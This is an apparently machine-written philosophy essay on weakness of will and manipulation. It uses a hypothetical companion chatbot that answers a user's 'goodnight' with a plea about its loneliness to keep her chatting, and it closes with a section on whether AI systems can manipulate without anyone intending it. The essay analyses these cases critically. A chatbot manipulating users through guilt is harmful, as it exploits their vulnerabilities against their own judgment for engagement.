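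By this standard, whether Ana was weak depends partly on whether someone with ordinary self-control could have resisted the impulse she felt. In the invented trial of three replies to "goodnight", 86% of users left despite the line about loneliness. This doesn't show that those who stayed were weak, because many of the 86% may have felt hardly any pull. A system that picks its reply for each user could also provoke a stronger impulse in Ana than in almost anybody else. So a company can't show from its averages that she could have resisted. If a product became so effective that people with ordinary self-control couldn't leave it, its users would count as compelled, even if they felt weak.

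One may also doubt the step that led Watson to this standard. A good goalkeeper who lets in an easy shot was able to save it, and her failure need not have a deeper explanation. Likewise, Ana may have been able to leave but failed to use that ability on this occasion. It is hard to see what evidence would prove this about a single evening, but leaving promptly on most nights after similar pleas would count in favour of it.

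Harry Frankfurt held that people have desires about their own desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one they act on has a second-order volition. Frankfurt contrasted a drug addict who hates the addiction with a "wanton", who doesn't care which desire he acts on, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that the unwilling addict can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". Ana has the same kind of conflict. She wants both to chat and to sleep, and she wants to act on the desire for sleep, but she acts on the desire to chat.

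This explains why someone might feel afterwards that such an evening wasn't quite her own doing. But a student who decides to revise for an exam and goes to a party instead has the same conflict, and most people think that going to the party was the student's own act. Gorman reports that critics regard this as a fatal flaw in theories like Frankfurt's, because such theories cannot distinguish weakness of will from compulsion.

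Gorman fixes this by looking at why the person acts on the desire. People act compulsively when they act to get rid of the desire. They are weak-willed when, on reflection, they would give the desire at least a little weight for some other reason. The student, for example, would grant that the party was worth something. If Ana likes the conversation or cares about her relationship with the app, she is weak-willed. If she sees nothing in it for her and answers only to make the urge go away, Gorman's account puts her closer to compulsion, even though she could have left quite easily. By the orthodox test she would still be weak-willed. A designer who relies on a nagging urge instead of pleasure may therefore be doing something worse than the strength of the impulse would suggest.

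Gorman also warns that some standard examples of compulsion may not be compulsion in this sense. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps checking the oven may believe that checking will prevent a fire, in which case the checking doesn't go against their judgment. Nothing in Ana's story so far suggests that she was compelled. It is much more likely that she was weak or that her judgment shifted.

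### A numerical model of a momentary shift

Psychologists and economists often model temptation as delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. One common version, hyperbolic discounting, uses the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the reward's value to the person now, A is its value when it arrives, k is how steeply the person discounts, and D is the delay.

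Let k be 1 per hour, and suppose chatting longer is worth 1 to Ana when she does it, and feeling rested at seven in the morning is worth 10. At eleven the chat is available at once, so its value is 1. Rest is eight hours away, so its value is 10/(1 + 8), or about 1.11, and she leaves. If the plea raises the value of chatting to 1.5, she stays. These numbers are only illustrative, and the discounting is probably much steeper than most people's.

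| When Ana compares them | Chatting at eleven | Being rested at seven | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pm, before the plea | 1 | 1.11 | Leaving |
| 11 pm, after the plea | 1.5 | 1.11 | Staying |
| Noon, expecting the plea | 0.125 | 0.5 | Leaving |

At noon the chat is eleven hours away and the rest nineteen, so even at its raised value the chat is worth 1.5/12 = 0.125, against 10/20 = 0.5 for rest. If someone had described the whole evening to Ana at lunchtime, including the plea, she would have wanted to leave at eleven. As the evening goes on, the value of the chat rises faster than the value of rest and overtakes it at about 10:35.

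The reversal in Ana's preferences depends on the shape of her discount curve. If she discounted exponentially instead, each hour's delay would cut the value of any reward by the same percentage. With rest again worth 1.11 at eleven, the chat would be worth about 0.073 at noon and the rest 0.054. She would prefer the chat at both times, so at noon she would not object to chatting that evening.

The model fits a momentary shift of judgment well. At noon Ana prefers sleep, at eleven she prefers chatting, and the next morning she presumably regrets it. The model doesn't fit clear-eyed weakness, and Nora Heinzelmann gives the reason in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. In the economic theory behind the model, the option people choose is by definition the one they prefer and value most. If a woman orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really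 prefer a good night's sleep, then on this theory either the order or the remark is less than genuine. Hare would have said something similar. The model can therefore represent a change in Ana's preferences between noon and eleven, but not a case where she chats at eleven while still preferring sleep.

Julia Haas, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, offers a model that does allow this. She argues that the mind has several decision systems, including a deliberative one and a habitual one, and that control passes to whichever seems likely to be most accurate in the circumstances, even if another system rates a different option more highly. Suppose Ana has answered the app's messages within seconds every night for months. Her deliberative system may rate sleep above chatting while her habitual system goes on answering. She would then keep typing while knowing that she should stop.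 A plea sent as an ordinary chat message would exploit this habit, regardless of the plea's content.

Discounting suggests a method of self-control, which the psychiatrist George Ainslie has studied. People can make personal rules and treat tonight's choice as a prediction of what they will do on later nights. If Ana thinks that staying tonight means staying on the next three nights too, she should compare the totals for all four. At eleven, four nights of chatting are worth about 1.61 to her and four mornings of rest about 1.71, so she leaves even after the plea. But the method works only if she believes the prediction, and Holton points out that such beliefs are hard to justify, since many smokers give up for good after several failed attempts. The familiar plea "just tonight" works directly against such a rule.

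### Whether willpower runs out

The example has so far assumed that Ana's self-control is as good at eleven as at noon. Cholbi (2014), in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation*, argues that this kind of assumption is often false and that manipulators can exploit this. The argument starts from the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If that is true, people govern their later choices less well than their earlier ones. A manipulator can then build an environment that keeps demanding self-control and make the important request once people are worn down. An app could ask Ana to rate her day, then offer her a quiz, then a joke, and plead with her only after she has declined all three.

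According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), wearing a person down would be wrong because they may then form intentions that don't reflect the values they have thought through. *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) uses the same theory to argue against some marketing, which it compares to spiking someone's drink. Robert Noggle's definition of manipulation also uses weakness of will.

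Both arguments depend on ego depletion being real and large enough to matter, as it seemed to be when Cholbi wrote. A 2010 review that pooled earlier experiments had estimated the effect at *d* = 0.62, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a person who has just used self-control will do worse than one who hasn't about 67 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

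Larger tests found almost no ego-depletion effect. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect size of only 0.04. Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two leading supporters of the theory, objected to the task. They said they had approved it under time pressure, in the spirit of "Sure, go ahead" (quoted in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*), and promised their own test with better procedures.

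Vohs later led such a test, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked experts on depletion to propose suitable tasks, and 36 laboratories then tested 3,531 people. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a page. Half then did a second page under the same rule, while the others had to check for nearby vowels to decide whether to cross out each "e". All of them then tried to trace figures, some of them impossible, and the researchers recorded how long they persisted and how many attempts they made. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story, half of them without using the letters "a" and "n", and then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

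The effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. That corresponds to about 52 in 100 pairs of people, instead of 67. The data were about four times more likely if depletion had no effect than if its effect was around 0.30, which the team had chosen in advance as a compromise between the earlier results. This analysis excluded 30% of participants, mostly because they made errors, were not native speakers or used their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but tiny.

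These results count heavily against the version of Cholbi's argument in which three small refusals leave Ana with less willpower for a fourth. People who expected to find depletion designed the test, and it was large enough to detect a modest effect. But it doesn't show that exhaustion is harmless. Eight minutes of crossing out letters is very little compared with a long shift followed by an evening with a sick child. The harder tasks felt much more effortful than the easy ones, but they made people only slightly more tired, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Vohs and colleagues also found signs of a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, though this finding was exploratory and those people may have differed in other ways.

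Part of Holton's theory is also weakened, because Holton described willpower as a kind of muscle that tires in the short run, and relied on research from the same tradition. Holton's idea that people keep resolutions by refusing to reconsider them doesn't depend on this view of willpower, and neither does the observation that reformed alcoholics are far more likely to relapse when depressed, anxious or tired. If people in these states are worse at keeping resolutions, for whatever reason, a system that times its pleas to those states can still exploit them.

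Repeated pleas can also succeed without weakening a person's resistance. Suppose that Ana has a constant 90% chance of resisting each plea. She will resist five in a row only about 59% of the time (0.9^5), and ten in a row about 35% of the time. An app can easily make ten attempts. The calculation assumes that the pleas are independent, and in practice Ana might get better at refusing or delete the app. But a company that wanted to prevent such losses of self-control would do better to limit the number of pleas than to worry about how much willpower each one uses up.

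Recent research on self-control also puts less weight on resisting temptation in the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people may do better by planning ahead and relying on outside supports, and that those who seem most self-controlled may have formed habits that keep temptation from arising. An app that can message Ana first is a particular problem because it can bring back a temptation she had arranged to avoid. Her best defence may be to leave her phone in the kitchen and, if the discounting example is roughly right, to do so before 10:35, while she still wants to.

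## What makes an emotional influence manipulation

Weakness of will may explain how Ana stayed while thinking she should go, but it doesn't settle whether the app manipulated her. People take second helpings against their better judgment every day, and usually nobody has manipulated them into it.

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Ana's app gave her no argument for staying and made no threats, so its plea falls between the two. But so do a cheerful smile, a sad song and a smart suit at a job interview, and few people object to those. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from these other influences, and the debate is recent. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for managing other people's minds to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s.

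Five cases help to compare their answers:

- The open plea is the goodnight case as before, with the line about loneliness.
- In the timed plea, the app uses the same words but saves them for evenings when a model, which Ana has never heard of, predicts that she is lonely.
- The feed is Tom's, with the posts that enrage him at the top.
- In the film, a health agency shows a diseased lung and a man fighting for breath. Joe, a smoker, already knows the statistics, so he learns no new facts from it.
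- The scolding app belongs to Priya, who wants to run three times a week and has asked it to scold her whenever she skips a run.

Most people would probably call the timed plea manipulative but not the film or the scolding app, and would be unsure about the open plea and the feed. This is a guess about ordinary usage, but a definition that departs far from that usage needs a good reason.

### Bypassing reason

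The most popular view is that manipulation bypasses the target's capacity to reason. Subliminal advertising is the model case. If a message too brief to notice could really make people buy a drink, it would do so without deliberation playing any part, and this would be a clear case of manipulation according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The view also explains why manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion.

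Taken strictly, though, the definition covers almost nothing that people complain about. Ana reads the plea, considers it, and keeps thinking about going to bed while she types. Tom reads the posts and has opinions about them. None of the five cases bypasses reason completely, because people still think about the message or the posts, even though the hidden prediction and the ranking never enter their deliberation.

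The definition covers all five, along with the smile and the suit, if it is taken loosely to mean any influence that works by something other than reasons. Cohen argues that this loose reading would even cover speech in general. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, and the hearer works out the meaning from the speaker's tone and manner, which aren't reasons but are unavoidable in speech.

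A defender of the definition could say that emotion is often part of good reasoning, and that only some emotional appeals bypass reason. That is plausible, but we would still need a way to identify those appeals, which the definition was supposed to provide.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that people "aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. The best argument for this account is that people can discount or resist an influence only if they notice it. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes an example from 2012, when Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. It showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, to see whether this would change the emotions they displayed.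 Users could hardly have noticed which posts were missing.

On this account, the timed plea is manipulation because Ana doesn't know about the prediction and couldn't easily find out. With the open plea, she can see what she's being asked to do and roughly how the message works on her, so it isn't manipulation. Neither are the film and the scolding app, which are just as open.

The feed is harder to judge. Tom probably knows that the platform ranks posts to keep him there. He doesn't know that his angry reply last Tuesday put this particular post at the top, and he has no way to check. If his general knowledge is enough to rule out manipulation, the feed isn't manipulative. But requiring him to know the details would make a feed of gardening tips manipulative too.

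Guilt trips are a more serious problem because they usually happen openly. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but all weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels guilty and cancels. Even if she fully understands what he is doing, it is still manipulation. In Barnhill's view, manipulation doesn't have to be covert, though manipulators prefer to work covertly because it helps them succeed.

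Radim Belohrad suggests that influence is manipulative only if the manipulator's intention is hidden. The open plea might meet this condition, since the message expresses a wish for Ana's company while the business behind it wants her time. But Ana may know that too, and a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing.

Knowing about an influence doesn't reliably stop it either. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, report that one of them installed screen-time warnings but "happily clicks" to ignore them, and the other deleted email from a phone but keeps logging in through the browser. If Ana's company announced that it sends the timed plea when it thinks she is lonely, the timing would no longer be secret, but she might stay just as long. Secrecy is a good objection to the timed plea, but it doesn't apply to both pleas.

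### Trickery, and what makes an emotion fitting

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, and a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from them. These ideals are the ones the manipulator thinks apply to the target, just as lying depends on what the liar believes to be true.

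The main argument for this account is that it unites a wide variety of cases. Noggle's list includes a swindler who poses as a police officer, Iago working on Othello's jealousy, and Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. It also includes B. F. Skinner's students, who supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Only some of these manipulators lie, but all of them try to lead someone astray.

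The ideal for beliefs is to attend to what is true and relevant. The ideal for desires is to want most what one thinks there is most reason to do, so tempting people away from their judgment counts as manipulation. The app's reply that Ana was just getting to the best part of her story could therefore be manipulative even though it was true. Barnhill illustrates the ideal for desires with two examples. A baker who lets the smell of cookies drift out of an open window isn't manipulating passers-by, because the smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. A seller who bakes cookies before showing a house is manipulating buyers, because the smell isn't an acceptable reason to buy a house.

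An emotion is fitting when it suits the facts. It can fail to fit because it rests on a false belief, as Othello's jealousy does. It can also be the wrong kind of emotion. In one of Noggle's examples, Peter has reason to be sad that Mary has to cancel a picnic, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her instead. Or the emotion can be the right kind but too strong. Janice's father thinks the trip is a waste of money, and he makes her feel guiltier than he believes she should. Barnhill contrasts this with a version in which Janice has embezzled from her employer and her father repeatedly tells her that it was wrong. He isn't manipulating her in that case, because she ought to feel guilty.

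Finally, an emotion can fit its object but direct attention to the wrong thing. Fear helps people when it makes them notice an approaching tornado. Noggle describes a couple, Jack and Jill, discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack mentions the lay-offs Jill fears at her workplace to make her anxious and easier to bully. Her anxiety fits her situation at work but has nothing to do with the holidays.

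An appeal to emotion therefore isn't manipulative as such. In a passage that Barnhill quotes, Noggle imagines describing starving children so vividly that the listener becomes sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. The description brings the listener's feelings closer to what the facts call for, even though it isn't an argument. The film does the same for Joe, who knows that smoking kills but has never felt much afraid of it. If its makers had implied that one cigarette does that to a lung, they would have been trying to cause more fear than the facts support. Barnhill thinks that disputes over whether a sad film is manipulative are often disagreements about how sad its events should make people. Noggle admits that no formula settles such questions, and reasonable people can differ over whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance.

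The pleas make Ana feel guilty. Strong guilt would be fitting if she wronged someone by logging off, but nothing in the story suggests that she does. The guilt also makes her think about the app's loneliness when the alarm at seven matters more. The company presumably doesn't believe that she owes the app her evening. Both pleas are therefore manipulative on the trickery account, even though Ana has no false belief about what the app is. The hidden prediction doesn't change this verdict, although it may well make the plea more effective.

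Tom's anger is partly fitting, because the posts do insult people like him. Klenk uses a similar case against Noggle in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. A politician makes sexist remarks to enrage the opposition, expecting their anger to put off undecided voters. The anger is reasonable, yet the politician seems to be manipulating the people who feel it. Noggle could reply that anger keeps Tom's attention on a stranger's joke when he meant to start work. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the politician's opponents, who are attending to something that matters.

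Priya's case shows a gap in Noggle's account. A missed run warrants mild regret at most, so an app that calls her a disgrace causes excessive guilt. But it also makes her want to run as much as she thinks she should, which is the account's ideal for desires. Noggle gives no rule for an influence that corrects one lever by disturbing another. However, Noggle says a psychologist who conditions patients to want what they already think they have reason to do is giving therapy, which suggests leniency towards the scolding app.

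Barnhill adds a condition about self-interest. She defines manipulation as intentionally and directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the manipulator's ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in the person's interest or are probably not in their interest in the present context. She added the condition because of a fictional adviser who tells a president that starting a war would help him get re-elected. The president becomes more selfish than he should be, but the adviser seems only to have given advice. She includes "typically" because manipulation sometimes benefits people, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Excessive guilt is typically bad for people, so Barnhill's definition would probably include the harsh version of Priya's app even if it gets her out running.

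### Pressure and playing on a weakness

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example of manipulation in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced by any argument, but takes the drug because it is awkward to resist the doctor. The reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that persuasion exerts no pressure and coercion exerts a great deal, so manipulation may be whatever exerts an amount in between.

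This deals well with guilt trips and nagging, and it covers both pleas. The feed puts no pressure on Tom, who could close it without letting anyone down. The film puts none on Joe either, since nobody will blame him if he keeps smoking. The scolding app does pressure Priya, but she asked it to, and it seems strange to say that she arranged her own manipulation.

On Joel Rudinow's narrower account, people try to manipulate someone when they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His best-known example is much like the open plea. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife, who hasn't had an evening with him for two weeks, begins to seduce him. He protests that he doesn't want to be tempted and accuses her of manipulating him into staying at home, and she admits it at once. Like Ana, Jones has decided to leave and understands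 exactly what is being used to stop him.

If soft-heartedness is Ana's weakness and a quick temper is Tom's, this account counts both pleas and the feed as manipulation. It doesn't count the film, because fear of a deadly disease is hardly a weakness. Priya's case is again awkward, because she has asked an app to use one of her weaknesses, a tendency to feel guilty, against another.

Cohen objects more generally to measuring manipulation by pressure. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse, yet the threat is coercion and the offer is at most manipulation. Cohen adds that much manipulation, such as mentioning one's preferred option first, involves no pressure at all.

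### Interfering with a person's response to reasons

Moti Gorin thinks that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On the definition that Cohen quotes, one person manipulates another into doing something if and only if the influence is deliberate and non-coercive and one of these conditions holds:

- The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do it.
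- The influencer believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by that reason.
- The target's reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless deliberately leads the target to act for some other reason.
- The influencer uses means that do not reliably track reasons.

The pleas meet these conditions easily. Either the company thinks Ana has no good reason to stay, or it thinks she has one but wants her there for the revenue. The same goes for the feed. But an honest bookseller who gives you a good recommendation because the shop needs the sale also meets the condition about motives. Cohen points out that if people always act from self-interest, as many thinkers have believed, nearly all good advice would be manipulation. The condition about means is just as broad. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons, and neither do disgusting pictures,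 which could put Joe off broccoli as easily as off cigarettes.

Massimo Renzo's definition avoids most of this. He says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. The film doesn't interfere with any such effort by Joe, and the scolding app supports Priya's. Both pleas interfere with Ana's attempt to act on her reasons for sleeping. But the words "in order to" are a problem, because the company wants Ana to stay whether or not she has a good reason to, and it isn't obvious that anyone there is trying to make her fall short.

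### Noggle's mistake account

Trickery doesn't seem to explain nagging, and pressure doesn't explain Iago. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, finds it puzzling that one word should cover both, and offers an argument that they have something in common:

1. Some manipulation is pressure, such as nagging or threatening to sulk.
2. Manipulative pressure works only if the target acts from weakness of will.
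3. Acting from weakness of will is a mistake.
4. Trickery also works through a mistake, namely a faulty belief, desire or emotion.
5. So manipulative pressure and trickery are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake.

To define all manipulation, Noggle must also assume that there are no other kinds. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* presents the result as the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake.

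The argument depends mostly on the claim about weakness of will. Cohen reconstructs the reasoning for this claim, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that going to bed is worth 10 to Ana and staying up is worth 6, and that a friend threatens to sulk if she goes. If the sulk would reduce the value of going to bed by 5, bed is now worth only 5 to her, and she is right to stay up. The friend has changed which option is best for her, as a robber or an employer offering overtime might. If the sulk would reduce the value by only 1, bed is still worth 9. If she stays up anyway, she has chosen what she herself values less, which is weakness of will. Noggle claims that manipulative pressure is always like the smaller sulk, in that it gets people to respond out of proportion to what is at stake.

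This suits the goodnight case well. If Ana stays even though she thinks she should go, she makes the mistake Noggle associates with pressure. If the plea persuades her for ten minutes that sleep hardly matters, she makes the mistake he associates with trickery. If she stays because her first meeting really has moved to the afternoon, she makes no mistake, though the company may still have tried to cause one. Under the 2020 version, which is about attempts, the company also tries to manipulate users who close the app without a second thought. Barnhill would say the company manipulates only those who give in.

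| Account | Open plea | Timed plea | Feed | Film | Scolding app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Pressure | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
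| Gorin on reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Renzo on reasons | Probably | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Mistake account | Yes | Yes | If Tom stays against his judgment | No | Only if it misleads her |

The mistake account's verdicts come closest to the guess about ordinary usage, and it gives a sensible reason for each. For instance, if Tom opened the app because he wanted an argument, then on this account the feed doesn't manipulate him merely by giving him one. But the account's premise could be false even if its verdicts on all five cases are right.

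### When a friend sulks and when a chatbot sulks

People sometimes give in to manipulative pressure for good reasons. Suppose Maya makes it clear that she will sulk for a week if her friend Ana leaves a party at eleven. Maya really would be hurt, and Ana values the friendship more than forty minutes of sleep. Ana stays, and she is right to, but she may still feel that Maya has manipulated her.

Cohen makes this objection using a case from Barnhill. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. As you discuss it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. You judge, correctly, that going camping is now better than disappointing them. Cohen thinks this is plainly manipulation by pressure, although you have made no mistake.

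Noggle could reply that his 1996 article set aside cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances rather than the person, a difference he compared to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Barnhill likewise treats the camping trip as manipulation of a situation. Cohen answers that ordinary usage doesn't make this distinction, and that much of the current debate is about people who arrange other people's choices.

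One of Klenk's cases is harder to set aside. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Klenk used the case against the trickery account, but it also counts against Noggle's premise that manipulative pressure requires weakness of will. If Carola believes Mark, eating the lunch is surely sensible, so she doesn't show weakness of will by doing it. Yet people call this emotional blackmail, and it is a clear example of manipulation. Noggle's premise therefore looks false as a claim about what people do to each other, unless he narrows "manipulative pressure" to the cases that fit it.

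It may be closer to the truth about chatbots. Ana can defend staying at the party by pointing to Maya's feelings and to what a week of coldness would do to their friendship, but she can't be confident that the app will be unhappy if she leaves. If it greets her just as warmly the next day whether she stayed or left, then leaving doesn't harm the relationship, though she half expected it to. If she thinks going to bed is better and stays on the app anyway, weakness of will is the natural explanation.

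Cohen would point out that a healthy person is somewhat ready to yield to social pressure, even when yielding doesn't look like the best option. Other people often see things that we miss, even if they can't explain them on the spot. Maya may have noticed that Ana is upset and shouldn't go home alone. This is a good reason to have the habit of yielding, but it gives Ana little reason to yield when an app sets off that habit with a line the company left in because it kept users typing.

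But the company could then change the app to respond coldly for three days whenever Ana leaves. She enjoys their conversations, so she would lose something by leaving, and on some evenings she may be right to stay. On those evenings she would make no mistake, so under the mistake account, the plea would no longer be manipulation. This is odd because the app would be treating her worse than before, and a company could apparently clear itself of manipulation by making its chatbot carry out its threats.

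Noggle could say that the company is now doing something closer to coercion, which is wrong for other reasons. This reply is somewhat plausible, since the company invented the penalty and could remove it overnight, whereas Maya can't decide not to be hurt. But Mark could also stop whenever he liked, and what he does to Carola is still manipulation. The mistake account therefore works well for empty pleas but badly for pleas with a penalty attached.

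### Negligence and mechanisms

Klenk thinks Noggle focused on the wrong feature of manipulators. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level wants students to eat salad. If they choose it for a poor reason, that is a side effect he tolerates. Klenk concludes that manipulators are negligent, in that they don't choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person.

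This describes Ana's company fairly well. In the invented trial of three replies to "goodnight", the company chose the line about loneliness because more people went on typing after it, and would have chosen "Sleep well" if that had done better. The objection also has some force against the 2020 version of the mistake account, because the company could do this without anyone trying to cause a mistake. It has less force against the 2025 wording, which concerns how the influence works. Whether manipulation requires any intention at all is a further question that is important for software.

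Klenk's negligence account gives stranger results for the film. The film isn't manipulative if the agency chose its images to make the harm of smoking vivid, but it probably is if the agency tested twenty images and kept whichever made the most people quit. This holds even if the image is the same and Joe ends up with exactly the fear that the facts support. Priya's app has the same problem if its makers chose the insults by their effect on running. Klenk's account may describe careless influence well, but it explains little about what happens to the person being influenced.

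Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. In one of his counterexamples, a beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop. The father's hand is already in his pocket and his children are watching, so he gives. Cohen says the beggar has manipulated him, although the father has acted on his own values and made no mistake. The beggar chooses his moment much as the timed plea does, so the case suggests that clever timing can be manipulative by itself. But the case is less clear than Cohen supposes, because charities that write to people just before Christmas also choose their moment, and a father who is glad he gave has little to complain about.

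On Cohen's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating someone like a mechanism. Several features make that comparison apt, and none of them is necessary:

- The influencer intends to work on the person in this way.
- The influence gets into the person's head.
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
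- Its effects are unwanted.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

On Cohen's view, manipulation comes in degrees. The timed plea has most of these features. The open plea has fewer, because Ana can see what it is doing, and the feed probably has about as many as the open plea. The scolding and the film have fewer still, because Priya expected the scolding and wanted its effects, and the film hides nothing. This ordering matches the guess about ordinary usage at least as well as any definition does. But Cohen can't say whether the open plea is manipulation, only that it is more like the clear cases than the film is. He also holds that manipulation isn't typically bad, so calling an influence manipulation would do less to show that it is wrong than people assume.

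De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, have since announced a September 2026 debate issue in which Noggle and Cohen take up this argument. Each sets out a view and responds to the other's, and comments from four more authors are to follow in March 2027.

In a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise, Barnhill proposes a way to proceed without defining manipulation. When people call an online influence manipulative, philosophers should work out which feature concerns them and then ask whether it is really a problem. People who object to the timed plea may be objecting to the hidden prediction, to guilt that is out of proportion, or to both. A notice on the screen would deal with the prediction but not the guilt, which is also what keeps Ana up in the open plea.

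## Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

The company whose AI Ana uses tested three replies to "goodnight" and kept the one about loneliness, so someone did decide to use it. Suppose instead that the company takes a large language model, trains it further on the replies users liked best, and releases it. One night the model answers Ana's "goodnight" with a plea that no employee wrote, read or wanted, and she stays up just as late.

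Many definitions of manipulation exclude unintended influence. Noggle's 2020 version requires an attempt, Gorin's a deliberate influence and Barnhill's an intentional one. If the software has no intentions and its makers never intended a plea, then by these definitions nobody manipulated Ana. A company could escape the charge by deliberately not finding out what its product does. But people do talk about unintended manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness, but it also warns that AI-generated content may have unintended manipulative effects.

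*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and adverts that interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political view far-right videos urging insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The appalled viewers seem to be victims of manipulation, although the engineer only wanted to show people what they already liked.

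If the definition merely dropped intention, too many influences would count as manipulation. In another of the essay's examples, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, and a desire to get drunk overwhelms him. The stranger hasn't manipulated him. The essay therefore counts a feature of a system as manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency helps explain why the feature is there. The videos are in the feed partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, but the effect on Daniel doesn't help explain why the stranger looks like his ex-partner.

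### Klenk's carelessness account

Klenk's account, on which manipulators are negligent about other people's reasons, also does without a wish to mislead or harm. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, states it exactly. M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have to do, think or feel it.

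The second condition concerns the method. Parents who bribe a child to eat vegetables may care about the child's health, but helping the child understand nutrition isn't their reason for choosing the bribe. Klenk accepts that such parents manipulate their children but thinks this is often permissible.

Applying the account means asking whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users notifications. The notifications aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they remind people why meditating is worthwhile, but they are if the designers would have sent anything that increased engagement.

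This version still requires an aim, and it is unclear who aimed to keep Ana up. The company wanted people to like its app but had no view about pleas. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore replaces the aim with a function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no one person intended that. On this account, influence is manipulation if it has the function of affecting people and the goal of revealing reasons to them doesn't explain the choice of method. Klenk also replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously.

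On this view, whether a system manipulates depends on why it produces its words, as with Priya's scolding app. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and responds, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The line is manipulative if the assistant produces it because shame reduces orders, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose those words to show the user a reason to eat differently.

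### A storm, an advertiser and a feed

Suppose a storm frightens Joe so badly that he cancels a visit he should have made. The storm has no aim. It also has no function, since it would have blown just as hard if nobody had feared it. Both versions of Klenk's account, and the account in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, correctly imply that the storm did not manipulate Joe.

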